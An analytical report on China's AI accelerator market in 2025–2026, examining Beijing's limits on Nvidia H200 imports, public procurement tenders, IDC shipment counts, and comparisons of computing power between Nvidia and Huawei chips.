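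The price a year earlier was also unofficial, since the United States still barred the H200 from China. Legalising exports should have lowered the price, but it tripled as demand for AI computing grew and only small official shipments got through. Beijing's refusal to approve imports was not the only cause, because demand was also growing elsewhere and Chinese customs had begun cracking down on smuggled chips in October 2025. But a high price in Shenzhen while hundreds of thousands of H200s sit across the border in Hong Kong is what one would expect when an import restriction is holding back supply. Newer Blackwell servers were on offer for more than 20 million yuan, but they were scarce mainly because US rules keep them out of China.

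High prices also help to interpret the $0.4 billion charge that Nvidia had announced in August, when it said demand for the H200 had diminished. Nvidia cannot count on sales to companies that want the chip but cannot import it, so the demand it could serve had probably fallen, rather than the number of chips Chinese companies would have bought if Beijing had let them.

### Nvidia for training, domestic chips for inference

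The Information reported in July that the permitted H200s were for training and that Beijing wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's more easily for inference than for training, because inference depends less on Nvidia's speed and on CUDA.

The division also gives domestic chipmakers a large market that they can already serve. As more people use AI products, companies need more inference chips, whereas a laboratory can train one model at a time on a fixed cluster. Orders for inference chips would give Huawei and Cambricon money and experience to improve their training chips.

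A small number of H200s, such as 10,000, can train a large model, but they leave little capacity for the many experiments that precede a final run. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and the developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, or 12 trillion trillion operations in total. An H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that rate, which is reasonable for a well-run cluster, 10,000 H200s would finish in about 35 days. The American allowance of 100,000 chips per company would have let each company run ten such jobs at once.

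Beijing's preference for keeping the chips outside the mainland fits the same division between training and inference. A model can be trained far from its users because nobody is waiting for an answer. Inference works better near the users, and services that handle Chinese customers' data have legal reasons to stay in China. If the H200s go to Hong Kong or further abroad, domestic chips can handle the inference that remains in mainland data centres.

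Officials would find the division between training and inference hard to enforce. An H200 bought for training can also run a chatbot. Training now includes a lot of inference too, because developers have models generate millions of answers, score them and learn from the best ones. A company could truthfully describe all of this as training. Limiting the number of chips is much easier to enforce than limiting how they are used, which may be why Beijing did both.

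### Fear of dependence

Reuters attributes Beijing's restrictions mainly to concern about relying on American technology. China had good reason for that concern. Washington cut off the H20 in April 2025 with almost no warning, and 19 months later Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 without explaining why. A company that had planned its next data centre around either chip would have had to start again. Bloomberg reported that Beijing also cited cybersecurity, as it had when objecting to the H20.

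This explanation is doubtful because a chip already in China keeps working after Washington stops further sales. A government worried only about a sudden loss of supply should have admitted the 600,000 H200s as a reserve. ByteDance followed that reasoning when it bought heavily in 2025. Asking companies to keep their chips in Hong Kong or abroad also leaves them dependent on Nvidia and puts the hardware outside mainland control, a danger shown by the American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres.

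The fear of dependence makes more sense if it is about software and habits. Engineers have more reason to keep writing for CUDA with each new H200 cluster, so a reserve that protects China for three years could also delay its move to domestic chips by three years. The cybersecurity concern is also easier to understand for inference, where a hidden shut-off could interrupt services that millions of people use and a leak could expose their data. But that concern is hard to reconcile with letting ByteDance and Tencent, two of the country's most important AI developers, install 10,000 H200s each.

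### Protecting demand for domestic chips

The Financial Times' sources said Beijing wanted the H200s outside the mainland for a more commercial reason, to support domestic chipmakers' growth. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, likewise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Several reported conditions would serve this purpose. Companies had to explain why a domestic chip would not meet their needs, and officials had considered tying H200 purchases to purchases of domestic chips and wanted inference to run on Chinese processors.

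The best objection is that Chinese chipmakers did not need the protection. If Huawei and its competitors could already sell everything they made, H200 imports would have taken no sales from them, and blocking the imports only left AI companies short of computing power. Shi Shenchang, an export control lawyer in Shanghai, told Feng that China might allow the H200 in because domestic chips were unlikely to close the gap in the near term. Lennart Heim saw the H20 guidance as a way to let Nvidia fill whatever demand Huawei could not. By that logic, Beijing should have admitted far more H200s than it did.

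Chinese chipmakers' future sales may need protection even when their current stock is sold out. New production lines take years to build, and investors will not fund them if they expect many better American chips to arrive in the meantime. Software companies are also more willing to adapt their products to Huawei's chips when their customers cannot get Nvidia's. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the July approvals were a temporary way to relieve the shortage of chips for training while domestic chipmakers caught up. Beijing may still have approved too few imports, especially if officials did not know how quickly domestic factories would expand.

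### Bargaining with Washington

When customs blocked the chip in January, Reuters raised the possibility that the block was a bargaining tactic. The timing was suggestive, since officials acted on the day Washington released its rule and relented two weeks later. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) interpreted the January approvals as a sign of warming relations before President Trump's planned visit in April. Refusing the H200 also put pressure on Nvidia, which had lobbied the US government for months to allow the sales and could be expected to lobby again.

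The H200 gave Beijing little to bargain with. Many of Washington's China hawks had opposed the sales from the beginning, so China's refusal gave them what they wanted. Reuters did not report any concession that Beijing was seeking in return, and by November China had not granted the large-scale approval that a successful bargain should have produced. Trade talks may explain the timing of some decisions, but not why Beijing would care whether ByteDance used an H200 for training or inference, or installed it in Hong Kong or Guangdong. Those distinctions matter a great deal to a government trying to reserve part of the market for domestic chips.

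## What tenders and project records show

Most reports about unpublished orders and H200 approvals rely on anonymous sources. Tenders are easier to check because the buyers publish them, usually with names, quantities and prices. Public bodies and state companies have to invite bids for most large purchases, so telecom companies, universities and local governments often appear in these records. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent rarely publish tenders. The records are therefore much better evidence about the buyers Beijing controls most directly than about the companies that use the most AI chips.

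### From a planned chip to an installed one

On 14 July 2026 Beijing's municipal big data centre invited bids for AI servers for the city government's cloud. Its tender file lists 20 servers of two types and a network switch, with a budget of 27.46 million yuan (about $4 million). Suppliers had until 4 August to bid. The winner must sign a contract within 30 days of the award notice, deliver within a month of signing and have everything running within three months.

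The tender also applies the 20% price advantage for domestic products. A bidder gets the advantage on its whole price if Chinese-made products account for at least 80% of its costs. The switch is about 8% of the budget, so a bidder could probably offer an imported one and still get the full advantage. Bidders sign a declaration that their products are domestic, but so far it contains little information about components. In a bid dated 20 May 2026, China Mobile's Guangxi subsidiary left the minimum Chinese-made share unfilled, which the form allows until the government sets a figure.

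A tender shows only that a buyer plans to purchase chips. The Beijing buyer must cancel if fewer than three suppliers qualify, if every bid exceeds the budget or if a major change removes the need for the purchase. A developer's investment plan or a local government's project approval is even weaker evidence, because the project may have no supplier or funding. Many such plans were cancelled in 2024 and the first half of 2025.

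Chips are contracted once a supplier has signed an agreement to deliver a stated number at a stated price, and installed only once they are in the data centre and working. An award notice cannot show that chips have been installed.

### What the state telecom companies bought

The telecom companies' biggest server tenders are overwhelmingly domestic, but most of them are for general-purpose processors (CPUs), not AI chips.

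| Tender | Size | Domestic content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China Unicom, 2025, general-purpose servers | 87,000 servers, budget 7.96 billion yuan before tax | Over 90% of servers |
| China Mobile, 2025–26, AI servers for inference | Over 5 billion yuan | Two-thirds by value for Huawei's software, plus some of the rest |
| China Mobile, April 2026, general-purpose servers | Nearly 63,000 servers | Over 40,000 use Arm, the design behind Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs |
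| China Telecom, 2026–27, general-purpose servers | 40,000 servers, budget up to 11.55 billion yuan | 28,000 tied to Kunpeng and 12,000 of the Chinese C86 type |

The 2025 figures come from Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025), and the 2026 tender figures come from The Next Web's *China Telecom's $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026). Huawei did not bid, and China Telecom did not name the processors in its notices. Reporters inferred them from the type of server and the six winning suppliers' public links to Huawei's Kunpeng business.

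These CPU tenders do not cover AI chips directly, but they help to separate Beijing's influence from Washington's. Chinese buyers could still get American server CPUs. In July 2026, for example, a Shanghai university signed a contract for servers with Intel processors. A shortage caused by export controls therefore cannot explain why the telecom companies chose Chinese CPUs for nearly all their new servers. They may have feared a future cut-off, but the *Xinchuang* campaign is a more direct explanation.

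China Mobile's 2025–26 tender for inference servers is the most informative about AI chips. The company split it into six packages. Four, worth just over 1.7 billion yuan, were for servers that work with Nvidia's CUDA. The other two, worth about 3.4 billion yuan, were for servers that work with CANN, Huawei's equivalent. The winners of the CANN packages included Henan Kunlun, Huakun Zhenyu and Yangtze Computing, which build servers around Huawei's Ascend chips.

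A Chinese supplier, Baidu's Kunlunxin, apparently provided most of the chips for the CUDA packages, which made up a third of the tender's value. China Mobile had apparently asked for Nvidia's software environment so that its customers could keep their code. Kunlunxin won orders worth more than 1 billion yuan for CUDA-compatible chips from ZTE, H3C and other China Mobile suppliers, according to *Baidu chip design unit Kunlunxin wins over 1 billion yuan orders*, a Reuters report in The Standard. ZTE and H3C were also the largest winners of the CUDA packages. If all of Kunlunxin's orders were for this tender, servers with foreign chips could account for at most about 14% of its value.

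Some later contracts explicitly exclude foreign equipment. TechNode's *China Mobile signs 155 million yuan deal for its compute platform* (February 2026) reported that China Mobile's Guangdong subsidiary had won a contract that excluded imported equipment and specified Huawei's Ascend 910C. TechNode put the platform's computing power at 160 EFLOPS, but that would require about 200,000 of these cards and leave less than 800 yuan for each. The correct unit is almost certainly petaflops, which is a thousand times smaller and would mean about 200 cards.

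China Mobile's much bigger longer-term plan is to build a network with 100,000 AI cards and more than 100 EFLOPS by 2028, using only domestic chips, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025). The company did not disclose its suppliers.

### The centre in Qinghai

In September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a large data centre in Xining, in Qinghai province, running on domestic chips. Alibaba's T-Head was the main supplier, and others included MetaX, Biren, Moore Threads and Enflame. The centre belongs to China Unicom, although MLex attributed it to China Telecom. Unicom's Sanjiangyuan centre in Qinghai is on Wallstreetcn's list of sites for clusters of at least 10,000 cards.

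Television coverage of China Unicom's data centre is better evidence of installed chips than a tender, although the list of suppliers does not show how many cards each had delivered. The coverage also shows that China Unicom was a large outside customer for T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit.

The broadcast is weak evidence about other centres, because CCTV had good reason to pick a showcase. It aired in the same month as the reported order to stop buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, so officials may have wanted to show that companies had an alternative. China Unicom's use of so many suppliers in one centre also suggests that it was spreading orders across the industry or could not get enough chips from any one of them. A customer training a single large model would probably have preferred one kind of chip.

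### Projects that still specify Nvidia

Other records show strong demand for Nvidia chips, including among public buyers. In November 2026 Reuters reported finding Chinese projects and equipment agreements worth more than 23 billion yuan that involved restricted Nvidia processors, mainly the H100, H200 and H800. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) converts the total to $3.2 billion. The buyers included universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments.

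According to the original article, AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), the S$3.9 billion total combines planned investments, signed contracts and finished installations, and covers buildings and power systems as well as chips. At the 437,350 yuan per card in one university's record, the whole sum would buy only about 53,000 H200s. By comparison, China Mobile alone planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan on computing in 2025.

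One project in the north-western province of Gansu was supposed to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived. Reuters also did not report what period the records cover. Some of the plans may predate the November 2025 order against foreign chips in state-funded data centres, and those would not show that anyone ignored it.

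Bloomberg had found the same problem on a larger scale in July 2025, when its reporters reviewed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. These showed plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts, with most of the chips planned for a single site in Xinjiang. Two former Biden administration officials thought there were only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China. If they were even roughly right, most of the planned chips had no identifiable source of supply. The approvals show what developers wanted, and perhaps what they thought would attract investors, but they are weak evidence of what the centres later installed.

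Contracts give smaller but firmer numbers. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million) in procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Many of the chips were hidden in large orders for other equipment. Washington's new H200 licensing policy took effect on the last day of that period, so it cannot explain the purchases.

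Reuters also reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutions buying restricted chips or renting access to them. The best-documented buyer is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the university recorded the purchase of two H200 cards for its management school. The supplier was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known company. EconoTimes noted that the record doesn't confirm that the cards were delivered or where they came from, so they are best described as contracted.

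The university also rented Nvidia chips through five contracts. In January its cybersecurity school agreed to rent two servers, each with eight H200s, for seven months. The rent for each server was about 441,000 yuan for the whole period, roughly what the university later paid to buy a single card. Because renting is so much cheaper for short projects, many users of Nvidia chips will never appear in purchase records.

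| Study | Records and period | How researchers identified chips | What they counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters, projects | Over 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures; no period given | Restricted Nvidia models in project documents | Project value of over 23 billion yuan, including buildings and power |
| Reuters, universities | 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 | Restricted Nvidia models in purchases and rentals | Individual cases, with no total |
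| C4ADS | Procurement contracts, 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 | Only chips that documents mention explicitly | At least 56 chips, 11.9 million yuan |

In all of these studies, the researchers looked for Nvidia chips instead of starting from a random sample of tenders, so their results cannot show what share of public buyers chose Nvidia.

### A state company sells Nvidia chips to a public university

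A July 2026 contract reveals more about Beijing's guidance than any of these totals. ShanghaiTech, a public university, agreed to pay the Shanghai branch of China Telecom 39.988 million yuan (about $6 million) for 24 servers with eight Nvidia H20s each, 192 chips in all. China Telecom had just chosen Chinese processors for 40,000 of its own servers.

The contract lists China as the servers' origin because Inspur, a Chinese company, makes them. Delivery and testing must take no more than 90 days. ShanghaiTech pays 30% in advance, 50% on delivery and the last 20% only after eight checks, including measuring the chips' memory speed and running common open-source models. These terms make the purchase far more credible than an investment plan, but the contract does not prove that the servers passed.

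By then, authorities had reportedly been discouraging the H20 for almost a year, and Shanghai had a 70% target for self-controllable computing power. A state company and a public university are unlikely to have published the contract on the city's procurement platform if it breached a general ban on Nvidia chips for public buyers. The contract is more consistent with the reports of narrower restrictions. Officials may have allowed an exception for research, or they may not have counted the fourth phase of an existing university cluster as a new data centre. The chips may also have been imported before the restrictions, so the contract does not show that Chinese customs was letting H20s in.

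### What a search for brand names misses

Buyers can describe a chip without naming it. A Tsinghua University specification calls for seven AI cards, each with at least 80 gigabytes of memory and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Each card must perform 26 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 51 trillion on 32-bit numbers. These are the published figures for one version of Nvidia's H100, which the United States does not allow in China. A search for "H100" would miss the document, where the only explicit clue is a request for 12 original Nvidia connectors.

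Other buyers are vaguer about what they want or have bought. In December 2025 Beihang University in Beijing invited bids to rent "H200-level" computing power, according to a Reuters report on LexisNexis. In principle, a domestic supplier could provide it. *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (Radio Free Asia, 2026) draws on a notice that gave the quantity only as "one batch" and listed a reseller's brand. Such records lead to undercounts of Nvidia chips, and C4ADS says its own total is almost certainly too low. Overcounts are also possible, as China Mobile's CUDA packages show.

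Published records probably omit more Nvidia purchases than Huawei ones, so they may make public buyers look more reliant on domestic chips than they are. A state company that buys Huawei chips has good reason to advertise it, while a university on an American blacklist has good reason to hide an Nvidia purchase.

### Whether anyone uses the domestic chips

A data centre can meet a quota with chips it barely uses. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the MIIT, published *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, a report on AI computing centres. The report found large differences in how heavily centres were used and singled out those built by local governments and state investment companies as needing improvement, although the MIIT promotes such centres. It gives no national average utilisation rate to compare with the 20–30% that Reuters'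 sources had estimated.

CAICT said the centres were little used because many builders had not worked out who their customers would be and had paid more attention to construction than to running the centres. Training a large general model takes a cluster of around 10,000 cards, whereas a typical local centre is suited to inference and to adapting smaller models. These problems could leave a small centre idle whether it used H200s or Ascends, though CAICT did not compare centres with domestic and foreign chips.

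CAICT reports that a centre in the eastern city of Ningbo has had more than 80% of its capacity in use since it opened in 2023, and that a county-level centre in Lichuan, in central China, filled more than 80% of its capacity within three months. A centre in Hangzhou that runs entirely on domestic hardware and software has served more than 500 local companies and universities. These are selected success stories, and capacity described as "filled" may be reserved by customers but not in use.

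The telecom companies are better placed to use the chips they buy because they develop their own models. According to CAICT, China Mobile trained a model with 200 billion parameters on a cluster of domestic chips, and China Telecom trained its models on a pool of about 10,000 domestic cards in Shanghai. The state-owned financial institution whose domestic chips mostly sat idle lacked expertise in developing models.

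The domestic share of purchases can be misleading when chips sit idle. Suppose a city has 10,000 Nvidia cards that are in use 80% of the time and 10,000 domestic cards that are in use 25% of the time. Half the city's cards are domestic, but they account for 24% of the total hours of use. If a quota adds domestic cards that nobody uses, Huawei gains sales while the city's AI companies remain as dependent on Nvidia as before.

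## What IDC's shipment figures for 2025 measure

Published tenders come mostly from public buyers. The broadest evidence on the market, including purchases by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, comes from IDC, a market research company that estimates how many AI cards each supplier ships in China. By its count, Chinese suppliers' share rose from about 30% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, and to at least half in the first six months of 2026. But IDC counts slow and fast cards equally, and Nvidia's accounts suggest that only about a quarter of the 2.2 million Nvidia cards in the 2025 count were H20s that the company sold to China that year.

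### The 2025 count

*Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 1 April 2026) reported figures from an IDC report that Reuters had reviewed. Suppliers shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025. The supplier figures below come from the Khaleej Times copy of the story, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). The card numbers for the last three companies are calculated from their shares.

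| Supplier | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of all cards | Share of Chinese suppliers' cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | About 2.2 million | 55% | |
| AMD | About 160,000 | 4% | |
| All Chinese suppliers | 1.65 million | 41% | 100% |
| Huawei | About 812,000 | 20% | 49% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | About 265,000 | 7% | 16% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 116,000 | 3% | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 116,000 | 3% | 7% |
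| Hygon | About 80,000 | 2% | 5% |
| MetaX | About 66,000 | 2% | 4% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | About 50,000 | 1% | 3% |

The story gives only the figures in the last column for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar. Reading Hygon's 5% as a share of the whole market would give it 200,000 cards and wrongly rank it above Cambricon. The headline's "nearly half" also slightly overstates the actual figure of 41%.

Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin together shipped about 381,000 cards, almost a quarter of the Chinese total. The figures do not separate cards for Alibaba's and Baidu's own data centres from cards for outside customers such as China Unicom.

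Reuters gave three reasons for the rise in the domestic share. US controls had cut China off from Nvidia's most advanced products, Beijing was pushing government agencies and companies towards domestic chips, and many of the computing centres that local governments were building came with "implicit directives" to buy Chinese. Neither Reuters nor IDC estimated how much each contributed. Shipment data cannot show this, because a Huawei card counts the same whether its buyer preferred it, was following instructions or could not get an H20.

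News reports on IDC's next count, in October 2026, explained the same numbers differently. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) mentioned US restrictions on Nvidia's supply and the expansion of Chinese chipmakers, but not Beijing's guidance. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) added that Beijing was promoting domestic chips and required companies to get approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed.

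### When the share changed

For 2024, IDC counted more than 2.7 million cards, of which Chinese brands supplied more than 820,000, or about 30%. For the first half of 2025, it counted more than 1.9 million and put the Chinese share at about 35%. Subtracting the first-half figures from the 2025 totals gives a rough estimate for the second half.

TechNode reported that Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, so it must have shipped about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025.

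| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 (by subtraction) | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cards | Over 1.9 million | About 2.1 million | 2.008 million |
| Nvidia | About 1.21 million (64%) | About 1 million (47%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | Over 300,000 | Up to about 510,000 | 572,000 (28%) |
| All Chinese suppliers | About 665,000 (35%) | About 985,000 (47%) | 1 million to 1.33 million (50–66%) |

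The range for Chinese suppliers in 2026 is wide because the press reports do not give their total. Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) reported 133,000 cards for T-Head and between 50,000 and 100,000 each for Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads. Adding Huawei's cards, and using the percentages for the middle three, gives a total of about a million. The upper figure includes every card not from Nvidia, so it is too high if AMD was still selling.

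The Chinese share rose by about 5 percentage points between 2024 and the first half of 2025, and by about 12 in the following six months. During roughly those six months, Washington had promised to license the H20 again and let Nvidia sell the RTX Pro 6000D freely, while Chinese regulators were telling companies to avoid both. The timing is consistent with a strong effect of Beijing's pressure.

It is also consistent with a delayed effect of the American restriction on H20 chips. A company that lost its H20 deliveries in April 2025 and turned to Huawei in May might not have received its cards until the autumn. Because IDC counts shipments, its figures would show the effect of the restriction in the same months as the effect of the Chinese guidance.

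IDC's figures suggest that Nvidia sold more cards in 2025 than in 2024. All foreign suppliers together shipped at most about 1.9 million in 2024, and Nvidia alone shipped 2.2 million in 2025. The market grew by about 1.3 million cards in 2025, and Chinese suppliers accounted for nearly two-thirds of that growth. Other suppliers' cards did not replace Nvidia's on a large scale until the first half of 2026. The market was then only slightly bigger than a year earlier, but Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer cards and everyone else shipped about 640,000 more.

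IDC counted 1.016 million cards in the first half of 2026 that were not graphics processing units (GPUs), the flexible kind of processor that Nvidia makes, according to Huxiu's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026). They outnumbered GPUs for the first time. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon make these more specialised chips, so buyers were adopting software that differs from Nvidia's as well as changing brands.

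### How Nvidia's share could be "zero"

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. But IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about a million cards in China in the second half of 2025.

Both statements can be true, because Huang described current sales of advanced data-centre chips and IDC counted a full year's shipments of many kinds of card. Nvidia's quarterly filings support Huang on the H20. The company sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter ending 27 April 2025, before the American licence requirement stopped it from delivering another $2.5 billion. In the next quarter it sold none to customers in China. In the quarter ending 26 October, H20 sales were only about $50 million, although Washington had promised it licences.

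Nvidia took in about $2.8 billion from China, including Hong Kong, in the quarter to July and about $3 billion in the quarter to October, so "zero" was never true of its whole business there. That revenue included sales of gaming cards, networking equipment and other products that the H20 restrictions did not cover.

In an Associated Press interview quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had about 95% of the market before export controls shut it out. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* compared the company's 95% with IDC's 55% and called the difference a major contraction. The comparison mixes two sources and probably two definitions of the market. In IDC's count for 2024, when Nvidia could still sell the H20, all foreign suppliers together had only about 70% of the cards. On IDC's figures alone, Nvidia's share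 therefore fell by at most about 15 points from 2024 to 2025.

### How many of the cards were H20s

Nvidia's filings also allow a rough estimate of how many H20s it sold to China in 2025. The $4.6 billion leaves out sales from 1 to 26 January because Nvidia's financial quarters do not match the calendar. Nvidia's total revenue from China in the quarter ending 26 January was about $5.5 billion. The proportional share for those 26 days is about $1.6 billion, which overstates H20 sales because it includes other products.

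Adding the $50 million from the autumn gives a total of about $6.25 billion. At $12,000 a card, an assumed price in line with press reports, that would be about 520,000 H20s, and at $10,000 it would be 625,000. Nvidia had forecast no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the last two months of 2025, so those months are unlikely to change the estimate much. The H20s Nvidia sold in 2025 therefore account for perhaps a quarter of the 2.2 million cards.

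The write-down leads to the same conclusion. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for parts it had promised to buy. If each chip cost $6,000 to make, half the assumed price, the charge would cover at most 750,000 finished chips. Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. Even if all 750,000 had reached Chinese data centres by December, the year's total would be less than 1.3 million.

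### What else the 2.2 million may include

The value of the market suggests that many of the cards were cheap. China's market for servers with AI accelerators was worth $16 billion in the first half of 2025, according to IDC figures in Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 10)* (2025). That is about $8,400 for each of the 1.9 million cards, including a share of the server's processors, memory and casing. An H20 alone costs more than that. If all 1.21 million Nvidia cards had been H20s at $12,000 each, they would have accounted for $14.5 billion, leaving $1.5 billion for almost 700,000 other cards and the rest of the servers.

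IDC's card count may include some cards outside the servers it valued, which would make the true average higher, but the gap is still too large for the H20 to have been the typical Nvidia card.

One likely candidate is the L20, a slower card with ordinary graphics memory that Nvidia designed for China under the 2023 US rules. The April 2025 licence requirement did not cover it. Other likely candidates are the RTX Pro 6000D and gaming cards that operators put into servers. Such cards can run small models, generate images or process video, but they are poor substitutes for an H20 in serving a large language model.

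Some of the cards were probably H20s that Nvidia had sold earlier. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker or distributor, and the finished server may ship months later. H20s sold in late 2024 could therefore appear in IDC's count for 2025, and those bought in the rush before April could appear in the second half of the year.

Smuggled chips are a third possibility. The Financial Times estimated that $1 billion worth were smuggled over three months. At the H200's later price of $27,000, that would be fewer than 40,000 chips, so smuggling on that scale could explain only a small part of the gap. IDC might also have counted some Chinese-owned servers abroad, but Reuters described the shipments as "in China".

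IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards in the first half of 2026, which is even harder to explain because hardly any H200s had reached China by then. Nvidia executives put the chip's Chinese revenue at less than 1% of the company's data-centre sales, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. Even 1% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter to October would buy only about 40,000 H200s. IDC did not say which products it had counted or whether they included the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026).

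IDC's totals do not show how much Beijing's guidance reduced orders for Nvidia cards, because that depends on the mix of unexplained cards. If most were older H20s, new orders fell far more sharply in 2025 than the 55% share suggests, and the count did not reflect this until 2026. If most were L20s and similar cards, Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia products in large numbers while regulators discouraged the H20.

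### Counting computing power instead of cards

A supplier's unit share is its percentage of the cards sold. Its compute share is its percentage of the total computing power of those cards, which depends on how fast each card is and how speed is measured. Whether Nvidia or Huawei ranks higher depends on the measure used.

The H20 can do 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory. Huawei sold two main chips in 2025. The commonly published figures for the Ascend 910B are about 320 trillion operations and 1,600 gigabytes per second. The 910C, which joins two processors in one package, reaches about 800 trillion operations and 3,200 gigabytes per second. Both Huawei chips are much faster than the H20 at arithmetic but slower at reading memory.

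IDC's published figures do not break down either company's cards by model, so any calculation needs an assumed mix. If half of Huawei's 812,000 cards were 910Bs and half were 910Cs, the average card would do 560 trillion operations and read 2,400 gigabytes per second. For Nvidia, the table uses two assumptions. In one, all 2.2 million cards were H20s. In the other, 520,000 were H20s and the rest were L20s, which do about 120 trillion operations and read about 864 gigabytes per second.

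| Measure | Nvidia, if all H20s | Nvidia, if mostly L20s | Huawei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 812,000 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 326 EFLOPS | 278 EFLOPS | 455 EFLOPS |
| Memory speed, million terabytes per second | 8.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Nvidia shipped almost three times as many cards as Huawei, but Huawei leads by at least 40% when the cards are weighted by arithmetic speed. When they are weighted by memory speed, Nvidia leads by more than four to one if all its cards were H20s, and by a little under two to one if most were L20s.

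Huawei's lead in arithmetic depends on the assumed mix of chips. If all its cards were 910Bs, it would have only 260 EFLOPS and fall behind Nvidia in both cases. If all of Nvidia's cards were H20s, about 17% of Huawei's would need to be 910Cs for Huawei to match it. Smuggled chips could also reverse the result. An H200 does almost seven times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H20, so replacing about 154,000 of the 2.2 million H20s with H200s would be enough to put Nvidia ahead.

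Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth is more certain. Even if every Huawei card had been a 910C, their combined bandwidth would be 2.6 million terabytes per second, still below both figures for Nvidia.

The more useful weighting depends on the work. For training and for serving many users at once, where arithmetic speed matters most, the 41% unit share probably understates domestic chips' share of China's new computing power in 2025. For answering a few users quickly, where memory speed matters most, it probably overstates it. All these speeds are theoretical maximums that neither company's customers reach in practice.

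### Other estimates

Bernstein, an American research and brokerage firm, estimated that Nvidia had 66% of the market in 2024, which fits IDC's figures for that year. Its forecast that Nvidia would have about 8% in 2026 does not fit IDC's figures, because Nvidia had already shipped 678,000 cards by June 2026. If those cards alone were 8% of the year's market, Chinese buyers would have to take about 8.5 million cards in 2026, more than twice IDC's total for 2025.

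Bernstein's 8% forecast is a poor prediction of IDC's count, but it may be close to Nvidia's share of the narrower market for chips used in large AI clusters, if only the company's official sales are counted. Those sales of advanced data-centre chips to China were tiny for most of 2026, so an estimate that left out L20s, gaming cards and smuggled chips would give Nvidia a small share.

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher and research firm, counts far fewer Chinese chips than IDC. In *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, it forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of IDC's 1.65 million. Much of the difference is probably because DIGITIMES counts only high-end chips. If so, about 750,000 of the domestic cards in IDC's count were lower-end, and its Chinese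 total includes many cheaper products, as its Nvidia total seems to.

Morgan Stanley put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 35% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. IDC's figures for the same years were 41% and at least 50%. The bank expects self-sufficiency to reach 68% in 2027, when it thinks Chinese factories will be able to make many more advanced processors and more high-bandwidth memory. If it is right, limited supply was still holding down the domestic share in 2025 and 2026, which makes the share a weaker measure of how many domestic chips buyers wanted or officials demanded.

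The estimates agree more on the growth of Chinese chipmakers' share than on how the companies rank. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the domestic share above half in July, which fits IDC's count for the first six months. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described those two companies as set to dominate the AI server market, but IDC had Cambricon at only 5% of cards, behind T-Head. The Associated Press wrote in June that Chinese companies like Huawei were overtaking Nvidia in their home market, but by IDC's count Nvidia was still about 106,000 cards ahead of Huawei at the end of that month.

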